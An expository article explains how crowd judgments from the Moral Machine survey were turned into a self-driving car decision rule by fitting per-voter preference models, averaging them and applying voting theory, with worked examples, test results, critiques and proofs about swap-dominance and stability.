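# Using voting to turn crowd moral judgments into machine decision rules

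## Background: moral dilemmas, preference models and voting rules

Some decisions that people hand over to software have a moral side. Algorithms help match patients with donors in kidney exchanges, and the programmers of a self-driving car must decide in advance what it will do in an unavoidable crash. People disagree about the right choice in such cases, and further thought does not always bring them closer. Several groups of researchers have proposed settling these cases by a kind of vote. They ask many people to judge sample dilemmas, fit a statistical model to each person's answers, and let the models vote on new cases. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, calls this virtual democracy. It borrows from two older subjects: the statistical study of choice, and social choice theory, which studies procedures for combining many people's preferences into one decision.

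### No agreed answer and no time to ask

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, describe a car whose brakes have failed. It can stay on course and hit a wall, killing its three passengers, one of them a young girl. Or it can swerve and kill a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing against the signal. Engineers have no agreed moral principle to program into the car, because philosophers have debated the candidates for centuries and still disagree.

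The car also can't consult anyone, because it has only a split second to decide. People therefore have to give their judgments earlier, on other cases, and the system needs a way to apply those judgments to the case the car faces.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Moral Machine Experiment* that even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should resolve moral dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to use the cars. Because this argument rests on public acceptance, it gives carmakers and regulators a reason to find out what people think, even if they suspect that people are often wrong.

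### The Moral Machine survey as a source of data

Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website that presents crash dilemmas and records what visitors choose. It gathered 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people. Each screen shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed, with one outcome if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome that seems more acceptable. A session has 13 such dilemmas, though visitors may leave early or return to do more.

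In each outcome a small group of characters dies. The site draws them from 20 types: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, elderly man, elderly woman, boy, girl, homeless person, large man, large woman, criminal, male and female executive, male and female athlete, male and female doctor, dog and cat. The victims are either passengers in the car or pedestrians on a crossing. Pedestrians may be crossing legally on a green signal, illegally on a red one, or with no signal present.

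The draw is only partly random. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session come from six themes, two from each: pets against humans, lower against higher social status, women against men, older against younger, less fit against fitter, and a group against the same group with extra members. For a dilemma about sex, for example, the site picks one to five matched pairs, such as a female and a male athlete, and puts all the women on one side and all the men on the other. It then varies at random which group dies if the car stays on course, who is a passenger and what the signals show. The thirteenth dilemma is a random mixture. Awad and colleagues count 25,594,686 distinct dilemmas from the six themes, and more than 14 billion possible random pairings of groups. With so many possibilities, even a table of 40 million past answers can't be relied on to contain the public's answer to an arbitrary dilemma.

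A visitor to the Moral Machine who thinks a car should ignore sex and age still has to choose one of the two groups, and that choice is recorded as a preference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-style question itself. If they are right, part of what a model learns from the Moral Machine is an artefact of the question, and averaging over respondents will not remove it, since everyone answered in the same format.

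### From comparisons to a model of one person

Researchers in this field call each possible outcome an alternative, and each person whose judgments train the system a voter, even if that person never casts a ballot. In a pairwise comparison, a voter sees two alternatives and chooses the preferable one, which takes little effort. Ranking a long list in full is much harder, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes, because people struggle to distinguish among many options.

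To generalize a voter's answers to new cases, the system must describe all cases in the same terms, so it represents each alternative as a list of numerical features. For the Moral Machine, Noothigattu and colleagues use 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and 20 counts, one for each type of character. They add the total number of characters as a 23rd, although in a model that adds up weighted features, the 20 counts already contain that information.

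In one dilemma from the survey, the car kills a female doctor crossing on a red signal if it stays on course, or a male doctor crossing on green if it swerves. The two feature lists differ only in legality, the number of female doctors and the number of male doctors, so the voter's answer gives information about those features but not about how much the voter values children or dogs. A voter who chooses to stay on course may care about the law, the sex of the victim, or a little about both, and only further comparisons can show which.

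The system models each voter as a weight vector β, a list of numbers that states how much each feature counts for that person. Two alternatives with feature lists a and b have scores β·a and β·b, where each score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. A perfectly consistent voter would always choose the alternative with the higher score. People are not perfectly consistent, so the system uses a random utility model, in which the value a voter attaches to an alternative is its fixed score plus some chance variation. The voter chooses the alternative with the higher value.

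In the version that Noothigattu and colleagues use, which goes back to the statisticians Thurstone and Mosteller, the chance part follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance ½, separately for each alternative. The difference between the two totals then has mean β·a − β·b and variance ½ + ½ = 1. The voter prefers a whenever this difference is above zero, which gives

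P(voter prefers a to b) = Φ(β·a − β·b),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal: Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.84 and a lead of two points about 0.98. Suppose that some voter's weights give the death of the female doctor on red a score of −0.4 and the death of the male doctor on green a score of −1.1. The lead is 0.7, and the model predicts that this voter will choose to stay on course about 76 times in 100. Learning runs the other way. The voter's choices are known, and the system looks for the weights that make those choices most probable.

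The same model also covers more than two alternatives. Drawing a total for each alternative and sorting the totals gives a ranking, which may change with each draw. A single voter's model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible rankings. The Plackett–Luce model works the same way, except that the random part of each total follows a Gumbel distribution.

Because the score is a weighted sum, each feature counts the same whatever the other features are. Someone might hold jaywalking against adults but not against children. That view is easy to understand, but no weight vector over these features can express it exactly. Noothigattu and colleagues say they chose the linear form to illustrate their approach, and that more complex models could replace it.

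### From many preferences to one choice

Once the system has a model of each voter, it can predict how each would rank the alternatives in a new dilemma. These rankings together form a preference profile. For most purposes, the profile only needs to record the share of voters who hold each ranking. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, a set of tied winners or a collective ranking.

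Three voting rules come up repeatedly in this work. Under plurality, the alternative ranked first on the most ballots wins. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot. Copeland's rule gives an alternative one point for each other alternative it beats in a head-to-head majority vote.

Suppose nine voters must choose among A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

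| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Borda (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Copeland (majority wins) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

A wins under plurality, although five of the nine voters rank it last. In head-to-head contests, A loses to both B and C by five votes to four. B has the fewest first places, but nobody ranks it last, and it beats both A and C, the latter by six votes to three. Borda pointed out this defect in 1784. It is serious if A, B and C are three ways for a car to crash, because the vote is meant to find the outcome that people on the whole find least terrible.

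Borda and Copeland agree here, but they can disagree. Procaccia and Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, give an example with three voters and four alternatives. Two voters rank them a, b, c, d and the third ranks them b, c, d, a. Copeland selects a, which beats each of the others by two votes to one. Borda selects b, which gets 7 points to a's 6 because the third voter ranks a last. Which answer is better depends on whether one voter's strong objection should outweigh a bare majority. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, sided with the majority, and their followers still disagree. Procaccia and Singh also present a profile of 100 voters and five alternatives in which plurality elects a, Borda elects b, and c beats every rival head to head. Repeatedly eliminating the alternative with the fewest first places elects d.

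Majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet discovered. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each alternative wins one comparison and loses one, so Copeland's rule declares a three-way tie.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while also following unanimous preferences, letting no single person dictate the result, and ranking each pair of alternatives solely by how people rank that pair (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Designers of voting systems therefore have to choose which of these requirements to give up, and the theorem does not determine which. The Borda count, for example, gives up the last one.

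### Two proposals to let machines use votes

Two short position papers, published a year apart, proposed applying this theory to machine ethics. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) consider groups in which humans and machines make decisions together. They warn that a system that only aggregates preferences may reach outcomes that follow no ethical principle. They leave open whether the principles could enter the vote as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent or need separate treatment. Other voters can outvote a principle that enters as an agent. Making the principle a fixed constraint prevents this, but strict rules sometimes produce unacceptable results and give no answer in situations their makers did not foresee. Greene and colleagues propose replacing plain preference aggregation with a procedure that combines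 preferences, moral values and ethical principles, so that the preferences cannot override the principles.

Greene and colleagues also list how social choice theory would have to change before machines could use it. An ordinary election has many voters and few candidates, and the theory usually assumes that every voter supplies a complete ranking. A machine may face far more alternatives than there are voters. Its alternatives are combinations of features, much of the preference information is missing, and the computation has to be fast enough to be useful. The Moral Machine, with 13 answers per session and millions of possible dilemmas, fits most of that description.

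In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) wanted a general method so that engineers would not have to write ad hoc rules for every application. One of the two approaches they examine is game theory, which they think needs to be extended first. In the trust game, one player may give part of $100 to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount given, and the second player may return some of the money. The standard analysis predicts that neither player will give anything, but people generally do, partly because many feel it is wrong to betray someone who has trusted them.

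The other approach is machine learning, in which researchers describe dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collect human judgments on them, and train a system to generalise. For a self-driving car, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For allocating a kidney, they might include the urgency of the patient's need and the chance that the body rejects the organ. Even for kidneys, the list of features is open to dispute. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it should matter that one potential recipient has made a large donation to medical research and another has not.

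People will disagree about such features, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest several ways to proceed. A system could adopt the values of one person or group, or only the values that everyone shares. It could also aggregate people's values, for instance by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". The five-page paper makes this proposal in a parenthesis and adds only a later remark that individual moral mistakes may cancel out in the aggregate. It also notes that people respond differently to the same dilemma when the wording changes, which is a problem for any survey of this kind. A system built to predict human judgments would have to reproduce that inconsistency, while one meant to make coherent judgments might have to avoid it.

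Neither paper chose a voting rule or collected judgments. Noothigattu and colleagues, who credit both papers, applied the suggestion to the Moral Machine's data and built a working system, which they presented at a conference in 2018.

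## The 2018 Moral Machine voting system, step by step

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the work into four steps. They collect pairwise comparisons from many voters, learn a weight vector from each voter's answers, and average all the weight vectors into a single summary model. When a car faces a dilemma that neither braking nor the law can resolve, the system scores each available alternative with the summary model and picks the one with the highest score. The first three steps happen in advance on ordinary computers, with no time limit.

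### Learning 1.3 million weight vectors

Noothigattu and colleagues copied the Moral Machine's data while the survey was still collecting answers. Their copy held 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, an average of 14 each. That is fewer than the few dozen per voter suggested in their general description of the method.

They fit each voter separately. Suppose a voter has made n comparisons. In comparison j, let Xⱼ be the feature list of the alternative the voter chose and Zⱼ the feature list of the one the voter rejected. The random utility model gives this choice the probability Φ(β·(Xⱼ − Zⱼ)). If the chance variation in one comparison is independent of the others, the probability of the whole set of answers is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, called the log-likelihood:

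L(β) = log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + log Φ(β·(X₂ − Z₂)) + … + log Φ(β·(Xₙ − Zₙ)).

The voter's learned weight vector is the β that maximizes L. An answer with probability 0.98 under the model adds −0.02 to the sum, while one with probability 0.02 adds −3.9, so the best weights give few of the voter's answers a very low probability.

Searching through all possible lists of 23 numbers is easy here because L is concave, which means that its graph bends downward in every direction, like a dome. The function log Φ(t) is concave because it climbs steeply while t is negative and flattens out towards zero as t grows. Each term of L applies log Φ to a weighted sum of the entries of β, which keeps the term concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. A program that keeps moving uphill therefore can't get stuck on a lesser peak. Noothigattu and colleagues credit the linear scores for this, and it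 let them fit 1.3 million models. A richer account of moral judgment would need new methods for both learning and averaging.

A concave function can lack a peak. This happens here when some weight vector agrees with every answer a voter gave, because doubling all its weights makes those answers more probable, and each further doubling makes them slightly more probable still. This is more likely when a voter has given fewer answers.

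### One model in place of 1.3 million

A car could in principle carry every voter's model and hold the vote on the spot. Noothigattu and colleagues rule this out, because the car has only a split second, and they combine the models beforehand. The summary model has the same form as a single voter's model. Its weight vector is the plain average of the N individual ones:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

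Noothigattu and colleagues say the summary model would ideally reproduce the voters' mean profile. This profile averages, over all voters, the probability that each voter's model gives to each ranking. But ten alternatives have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and when the chance variation is normally distributed, the probability of even one ranking can be hard to compute. The researchers saw no straightforward way to find the weights whose profile comes closest to the mean profile.

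They matched something easier instead, namely the value that voters attach to each alternative taken by itself. Voter i's value for an alternative with feature list x follows a normal distribution with mean βᵢ·x and variance ½. The average of all N voters' values is also normal, with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N). In a summary model with weights β, the value has mean β·x and variance ½. To measure the gap between these last two distributions, Noothigattu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. In this case it equals

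a constant + (β̄·x − β·x)².

The squared term is zero for every alternative x when β = β̄, so the plain average is the best possible summary by this measure (Proposition 5.1 in the paper).

The proposition is correct, but it concerns a different quantity from the one the summary model was meant to match. Suppose half the voters give an alternative a score of 5 and the other half give it −5. The mean profile contains two opposed camps. The average value is close to zero with almost no spread, because the chance variations of a million people cancel out. The summary model puts one person's chance variation around that zero, so it describes a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent. The proposition does not limit how much the two profiles can differ, so only a test can show whether the average still picks the right winner.

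The need for a shortcut also depends on the voting rule. Under the Borda count, an alternative's expected score is the sum of its chances of beating each rival, and a voter's model gives each chance as a single value of Φ. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so an exact Borda vote among all the models takes about 59 million values of Φ. A modern graphics processor can compute these in well under a second, so speed is a weaker argument for averaging than it first appears, at least under Borda. Averaging also reduces the models to 23 numbers that a regulator could read and argue about.

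The car then only has to multiply each alternative's features by the averaged weights, add up the results, and choose the alternative with the highest total. It doesn't need to hold a vote, because Noothigattu and colleagues proved that almost any familiar voting rule, applied to the profile that the summary model generates, would select the same alternative.

### A worked example with three voters

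This example uses three invented voters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and three features: how many people die, how many of the dead are children, and how many of the dead were crossing on red. Each voter answers 30 comparisons. Ten are between one death and two, ten are between an adult's death and a child's, and ten are between the death of someone crossing on red and the death of someone crossing on green. Everything else in each pair is equal. The table shows how often, out of ten, each voter made the choice named at the top of the column.

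| Voter | One death rather than two | An adult rather than a child | Someone on red rather than someone on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Chloe | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Because each comparison changes one feature by one unit, the log-likelihood splits into a separate part for each weight. Each part is largest when the predicted frequency equals the observed one. Ana chose one death over two in 8 cases out of 10, and Φ(0.84) is 0.8, so her weight for each death is −0.84. The sign is negative because she preferred the alternative with fewer deaths. The same reasoning gives all the other weights. (Dilemmas on the real site often change several features at once, so a computer has to search for the peak.)

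| Voter | Each death | Each child among the dead | Each person on red among the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.84 | −1.28 | 0 |
| Ben | −0.52 | −0.25 | +1.28 |
| Chloe | −1.28 | −0.52 | +0.25 |
| Average | −0.88 | −0.68 | +0.51 |

Suppose a car with failed brakes can stay on course and kill two adults crossing on red, or swerve and kill one child crossing on green. The feature lists are (2, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). Under the averaged weights, staying on course scores 2 × (−0.88) + 2 × 0.51 = −0.74, and swerving scores −0.88 − 0.68 = −1.56. The car stays on course because that alternative has the higher score. If the car could also steer into a barrier and kill three adult passengers, that alternative would score 3 × (−0.88) = −2.64, so the car would still stay on course.

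The individual models provide a check on the summary model's choice between staying and swerving. Staying leads by 0.44 in Ana's model and by 2.29 in Ben's, and trails by 0.26 in Chloe's. Ana, Ben and Chloe therefore prefer staying with probabilities of 67%, 99% and 40%, which average to a share of about 69% in the mean profile. In the summary model, the share is about 79%, which overstates the majority but still gives the right winner.

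If the child is replaced by an adult, the summary model keeps the car on course, but a vote among the three individual models would make it swerve. Staying on course now trails by 0.84 for Ana and by 0.78 for Chloe, while it leads by 2.04 for Ben, so on average it leads by 0.14. The individual probabilities of staying on course are 20%, 22% and 98%, which average 47%. Ben counts only once in a vote, however sure he is, but averaging the weights doesn't limit his influence in this way, and people object to averaging as unfair for this reason. Ben's weight for red lights is large because he answered those questions consistently, and the model can't distinguish a consistent voter from one who cares a great deal.

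### How the steps performed in tests

Noothigattu and colleagues began with simulated voters because they needed cases with a known right answer to measure accuracy. Each voter had ten true weights, scattered around a shared mean. Each test case had five alternatives. The right answer was the Borda winner under the mean profile of the true models, which they estimated by drawing many rankings.

To test the learning step, the researchers gave 20 simulated voters random pairs to compare, generated answers from the voters' true models with random variation, and fitted weights to those answers. They then held the same Borda vote twice, once with the true weights and once with the learned ones. The two votes agreed in 84.3% of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. Guessing among five alternatives would succeed 20% of the time.

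To test the averaging step, the researchers assumed they knew the true weights exactly and compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner. Agreement rose with the number of voters and reached 93.9%. They also repeated the experiments, changing one setting at a time.

| Simulated setting | Learning, 30 comparisons per voter | Learning, 100 comparisons per voter | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
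| 5 alternatives, 10 features, 20 voters in the learning test | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 40 voters in the learning test | 89.3% | 94.9% | – |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

The learning figures measure how well the system predicts group decisions, not individual ones. Errors in different voters' weights partly cancel in the vote, which is why 40 voters did better than 20 with the same number of answers per voter. Adding features made the results worse because the same number of answers had to determine more weights. The Moral Machine models have 23 features and about 14 answers per voter, so each model is based on less evidence than in any row of the table. However, the Moral Machine has 1.3 million voters, whose errors may cancel. The simulated voters also followed the random utility model exactly, with linear scores and normally distributed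 random variation, and real people may not.

Nobody can ask all 1.3 million voters about a new dilemma, so the survey data can't show whether the system makes the choice they would make. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore tested only the step that averages the voters' models into one summary model. To estimate the mean profile, they repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's learned model. They then applied the Borda count to this estimate and compared the winner with the summary model's choice on 3,000 test cases. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two alternatives, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten.

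These numbers measure only what is lost when an average replaces the individual models. Both sides of the comparison use the same learned weights, so a mistake in the weights affects both. If the learning step had reversed the sign of every weight, each voter's model would represent the opposite of that voter's values. In a choice between two alternatives, the sampled vote and the summary model would both switch to the other alternative, and they would still agree 98.2% of the time.

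The test shows that, once the models exist, replacing them with their average rarely changes the winner. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from sampling, since the Borda winner is itself an estimate. The test does not support the claim Noothigattu and colleagues make on their project page, that the system's decision is likely to match what they would get by asking each of the 1.3 million voters and aggregating the answers. To find out how well the models predict people, the researchers would have had to fit them without some of the voters' answers, then compare the models' predictions with those answers.

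Those figures also average over easy and hard cases. If most test cases were lopsided, almost any sensible summary would do well on them, and most errors would occur in close cases like the altered dilemma above. As a possible improvement, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarizing the voters with a small number of models instead of one. Such a mixture could represent opposed camps separately. But their theorem about voting rules would no longer apply, and they leave open how to build the mixture and how to aggregate it quickly.

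### A last resort with disputed features

Noothigattu and colleagues want the system to act only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and no legal constraint determines what to do. They hope that designers will add ethical and legal principles over time. These principles need not cover every case, since the car can use the societal choice in the cases they leave open. This partly addresses Greene and colleagues' worry about strict rules in situations their makers did not foresee.

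The arrangement works better with laws that require a particular outcome than with laws that forbid basing a decision on certain factors. In 2017 Germany issued ethical guidelines that bar self-driving cars from basing decisions about human safety on age, gender or disability. The Outline's *What would the average human do?* pointed out that these guidelines would exclude a system like this one. They don't tell the car whom to hit, so it would still decide using the averaged weights, which differ for a girl and an elderly man. To comply, the designers would have to remove most of the 20 character counts and fit the models again, perhaps keeping one count for people and one for animals.

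The Outline also asked Procaccia, one of the system's developers, what it would do in some simple cases. It would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who is not a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone who is not homeless. The developers question whether gender and profession should help determine who lives.

They also see an opposite fault, that the features are too coarse because they leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. In the survey, everyone in the affected group is certain to die. A real car might have to weigh a fair chance of breaking a cyclist's leg against a small chance of killing a passenger, and the 23 features cannot describe that choice.

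Visitors to the site may also have known little about the dilemmas or clicked without much thought. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the resulting noise cancels out when they combine the models. That is plausible for random carelessness, but not for the distortion that Bigman and Gray attribute to the survey's format.

### Use in real vehicles

No vehicle maker appears to have adopted the system. Procaccia told The Outline in 2017, "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment", and called it a proof of concept.

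In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho, Herber and colleagues examined 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. They found no dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. The closest was Nuro's statement that its delivery vehicles, which carry no people, could put people's safety ahead of cargo in an unavoidable collision. Martinho and colleagues mention the voting system only as an academic proposal. Companies write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, so what the reports omit is weak evidence about what the software does.

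Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked with Ford on the ethics of self-driving cars, said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that manufacturers had generally rejected programming cars to decide who lives and who dies. He worried that people who read the research might think cars already used "crowdsourced ethics". His approach starts from the legal duty of care that drivers owe one another. The car obeys traffic law except where it must break it to avoid a collision. If someone else breaks the rules, the car may not avoid hitting them by hitting a person who was following the rules. For example, if a cyclist cuts in front of it, the car does all it can to avoid the cyclist, but it does not swerve into a car that is driving lawfully in another lane. This rule doesn't compare the people involved, so applying it doesn't require survey data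 about whose life matters more. Ford was using the work to draft requirements for its automated vehicles.

Gerdes grants that leaving dilemmas out of the program does not eliminate them, because the car will still do something when a collision is unavoidable. David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car should in theory never reach a point where it can't prevent the accident, according to Caradisiac's August 2026 article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. But Toyota, in a report quoted by Martinho and colleagues, concedes that no automated driving system is likely to prevent crashes entirely.

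Researchers still apply the learning step to answers from the same survey. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses a model closely related to the 2018 one to fit a vector of 24 weights to each country's answers, and treats the countries as the voters.

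## Why the choice of voting rule stopped mattering in the 2018 system

Plurality, Borda and Copeland can pick three different winners from the same ballots, so the designer of a voting system normally has to choose a rule and defend it. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that when a single random utility model generates the preference profile, every voting rule that meets a few mild conditions selects the alternative with the highest score. The summary model is of this kind, so the car can just compare scores.

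### What the theorem asks of a voting rule

Here, π(σ) is the share of voters who hold the ranking σ, and f(π) is the set of winners that the rule f selects from the profile π. The theorem requires three properties.

Anonymity means that the result depends on how many voters hold each ranking, not on who they are. Any rule that takes π as its input has this property, because π records only the share of voters who hold each ranking.

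Neutrality means that the rule treats the alternatives alike. If the alternatives are renamed on every ballot, the winners are renamed in the same way, so f(τ(π)) = τ(f(π)) for any renaming τ.

Monotonicity means that extra support never hurts an alternative. Suppose *a* is a winner, and some voters then move it up in their rankings without changing the order of the other alternatives. Then *a* is still a winner, and no alternative that was losing to it becomes one.

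A rule that is both anonymous and neutral has to allow ties, which is why f returns a set. If one voter ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, swapping the names a and b leaves the profile unchanged, so the rule has no basis for choosing one over the other.

Plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and Bucklin's rule have all three properties. Maximin picks the alternative whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. Bucklin's rule picks the alternative with the smallest k such that a majority of voters place it in their top k.

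Some rules that people might want for a car fail the test. For example, a rule that keeps the car on course unless two thirds of voters prefer swerving is not neutral. If the summary model gives swerving a lead of 0.3, it predicts that 62% of voters prefer swerving, so the car's method would make it swerve, while the two-thirds rule would keep it on course. Someone who thinks steering into a person is worse than failing to steer away from one could reasonably favor the two-thirds rule. The weights can't represent that view either, because none of the 23 features records whether the car swerves.

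### Swap-dominance

The proof compares alternatives two at a time. Take a ranking σ that places a above b, and let σᵃᵇ be the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Then a swap-dominates b, written a ▷ b, if

π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that places a above b.

The dilemma with Ana, Ben and Chloe gives an example. Their averaged weights scored staying on course at −0.74, swerving at −1.56 and hitting the barrier at −2.64. The Plackett–Luce model is easier to calculate with here than normally distributed variation. As Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, describe it, a voter fills in a ranking from the top, and the chance of choosing each remaining alternative is proportional to an exponential function of its score. With the three scores above and the model's scale set to one, the six possible rankings have these shares:

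| Place of the barrier in the ranking | Staying above swerving | Swerving above staying |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 46.9% | 24.1% |
| Middle | 15.9% | 3.6% |
| First | 6.5% | 2.9% |

Each row pairs a ranking with the same ranking after staying and swerving switch places. Staying swap-dominates swerving because the left-hand share is larger in every row. If the right-hand share were larger in even one row, staying would no longer swap-dominate swerving, however large its overall majority.

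A rule is swap-dominance efficient if it never selects a dominated alternative while rejecting the one that dominates it. In symbols, if a ▷ b and b ∈ f(π), then a ∈ f(π). This is a very weak requirement because swap-dominance is so hard to achieve.

### Why monotonic and neutral rules respect it

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a ▷ b, but a monotonic and neutral rule selects b and rejects a. Every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. The extra voters who rank a above b are the surplus, and in the first row of the table they make up 22.8% of the voters.

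Suppose all the surplus voters change their ballots in two steps. They first raise *b* to just below *a*. Since *b* was winning and has only gained support, monotonicity implies that *b* still wins and *a* still loses. They then lower *a* to *b*'s original position. This can't make *a* the winner, because monotonicity would then imply that *a* also wins when raised back to its previous position, where it was losing.

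Now that the surplus voters hold the twin rankings, each ranking has its twin's former share, so the new profile is the old one with the names a and b exchanged. Since b won under the old profile, neutrality requires that a win under the new one. But a loses under both profiles, so the rule cannot have selected b and rejected a under the old one.

### Why the highest score dominates

It remains to show that the alternative with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. Let a and b have scores μₐ ≥ μ_b, and take any two values u₁ ≥ u₂ that their totals, with chance variation included, might have. Either a gets the larger value and b the smaller, or the reverse. With normally distributed variation of variance ½, the first case is more likely than the second by a factor of

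exp(2(u₁ − u₂)(μₐ − μ_b)).

Neither bracket is negative, so the factor is at least one. In the example, staying leads swerving by 0.82, so if the two totals are one point apart, staying is about five times as likely as swerving to have the larger one. The Plackett–Luce model has a different formula, but its factor is also never below one.

The probability of a whole ranking is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets of totals that produce it. Each set that puts a above b is at least as likely as the set in which a and b exchange totals. Since the other alternatives keep their totals, any ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped, which is the definition of a ▷ b.

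Scores are numbers, so any finite set of alternatives has one with the highest score, and it swap-dominates the rest. A voting rule must select at least one alternative. If it selects any of the others, efficiency requires it to select the highest-scoring one too. The highest-scoring alternative is therefore always among the winners.

The theorem guarantees only that the top alternative is among the winners, so a rule that declared every alternative a winner would satisfy it. In this setting, plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin select only the top alternative unless scores tie. Bucklin's rule, however, declares a three-way tie when there are three alternatives with almost equal scores, because each ranks in the top two on about two thirds of the ballots.

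Some voting rules that the theorem doesn't cover still pick the same winner. One such rule repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes. It is not monotonic, because an alternative that gains support can change which one is eliminated first and lose as a result. But under these models, the remaining alternative with the lowest score has the fewest first-place votes in every round, so the alternative with the highest score wins.

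### What the car no longer computes

With ten alternatives, the theorem lets the system choose one using 230 multiplications, some additions and nine comparisons. Without it, the system would have to find the probability of each of the millions of possible rankings and then apply a voting rule to the result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns procedures that must work for every possible set of rankings. A single random utility model generates only a narrow range of sets of rankings. In all of them, a majority prefers a to b exactly when a has the higher score, so majority preferences can't form a cycle.

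### Stability when options disappear

A car may find that some of its alternatives were never available, for example because a parked truck blocks two of the escape routes. If the system had rejected those two anyway, losing them shouldn't change its choice. Noothigattu and colleagues call this property stability. Let Π(A) be the profile over a set of alternatives A, and let B be a smaller set taken from A. A rule is stable if

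f(Π(B)) = f(Π(A)) ∩ B

whenever at least one winner from A is still in B.

Borda is not stable in general. Suppose half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The table shows the points each alternative gets from one ballot of each kind, before and after removing u and v.

| Alternatives available | x | y | u | w | v | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
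| All five | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | x |
| Only x, y and w | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | – | y |

Voters are evenly split between x and y throughout. With all five alternatives, u and v stand between x and y on the first ballot, which gives x a bigger lead on that ballot. After u and v are removed, w gives y a bigger lead on the second ballot in the same way. Copeland's winner also changes from x to y, because x's two head-to-head wins were over u and v.

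Plurality fails in an example with three alternatives because removing one changes the result. In it, 35% of voters rank the alternatives a, b, c; 35% rank them b, a, c; and 10% each rank them c, a, b; a, c, b; and b, c, a. Here a swap-dominates b, but each has 45% of the first places, so they tie. If c is removed, a beats b by 55% to 45%. The difference comes from the 10% who rank c first and a second. They prefer a to b, but plurality counts that preference only after c is removed.

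Borda and Copeland both count every voter's preference between *a* and *b*. If *a* swap-dominates *b* and *b* does not swap-dominate *a*, both rules give *a* a strictly higher total, so *b* can't win. The proof for Borda pairs each ranking that places *a* above *b* with the ranking that swaps *a* and *b*. Each pair gives *a* an advantage equal to the gap between the positions of *a* and *b* times the difference between the two rankings' shares of voters. This advantage is never negative, and it is positive for at least one pair. Under Copeland, *a* beats *b*, as well as every other alternative that *b* beats.

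Borda and Copeland are therefore both stable under the Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models. In these models, alternatives with higher scores swap-dominate those with lower scores, and an alternative's score doesn't depend on what else is available. Both rules therefore select the highest-scoring alternatives in any set, and removing losing alternatives doesn't change the winners. Plurality is also stable under these models, since a higher score always brings more first-place votes. Neither model could have produced the profile in the plurality example.

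### Weaker conditions that cover more rules

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) replaces swap-dominance with two conditions that are easier to meet, since swap-dominance implies both. Alternative *a* majority-dominates *b* if at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. It position-dominates *b* if, for every *k*, at least as many voters rank *a* in their top *k* as rank *b* there.

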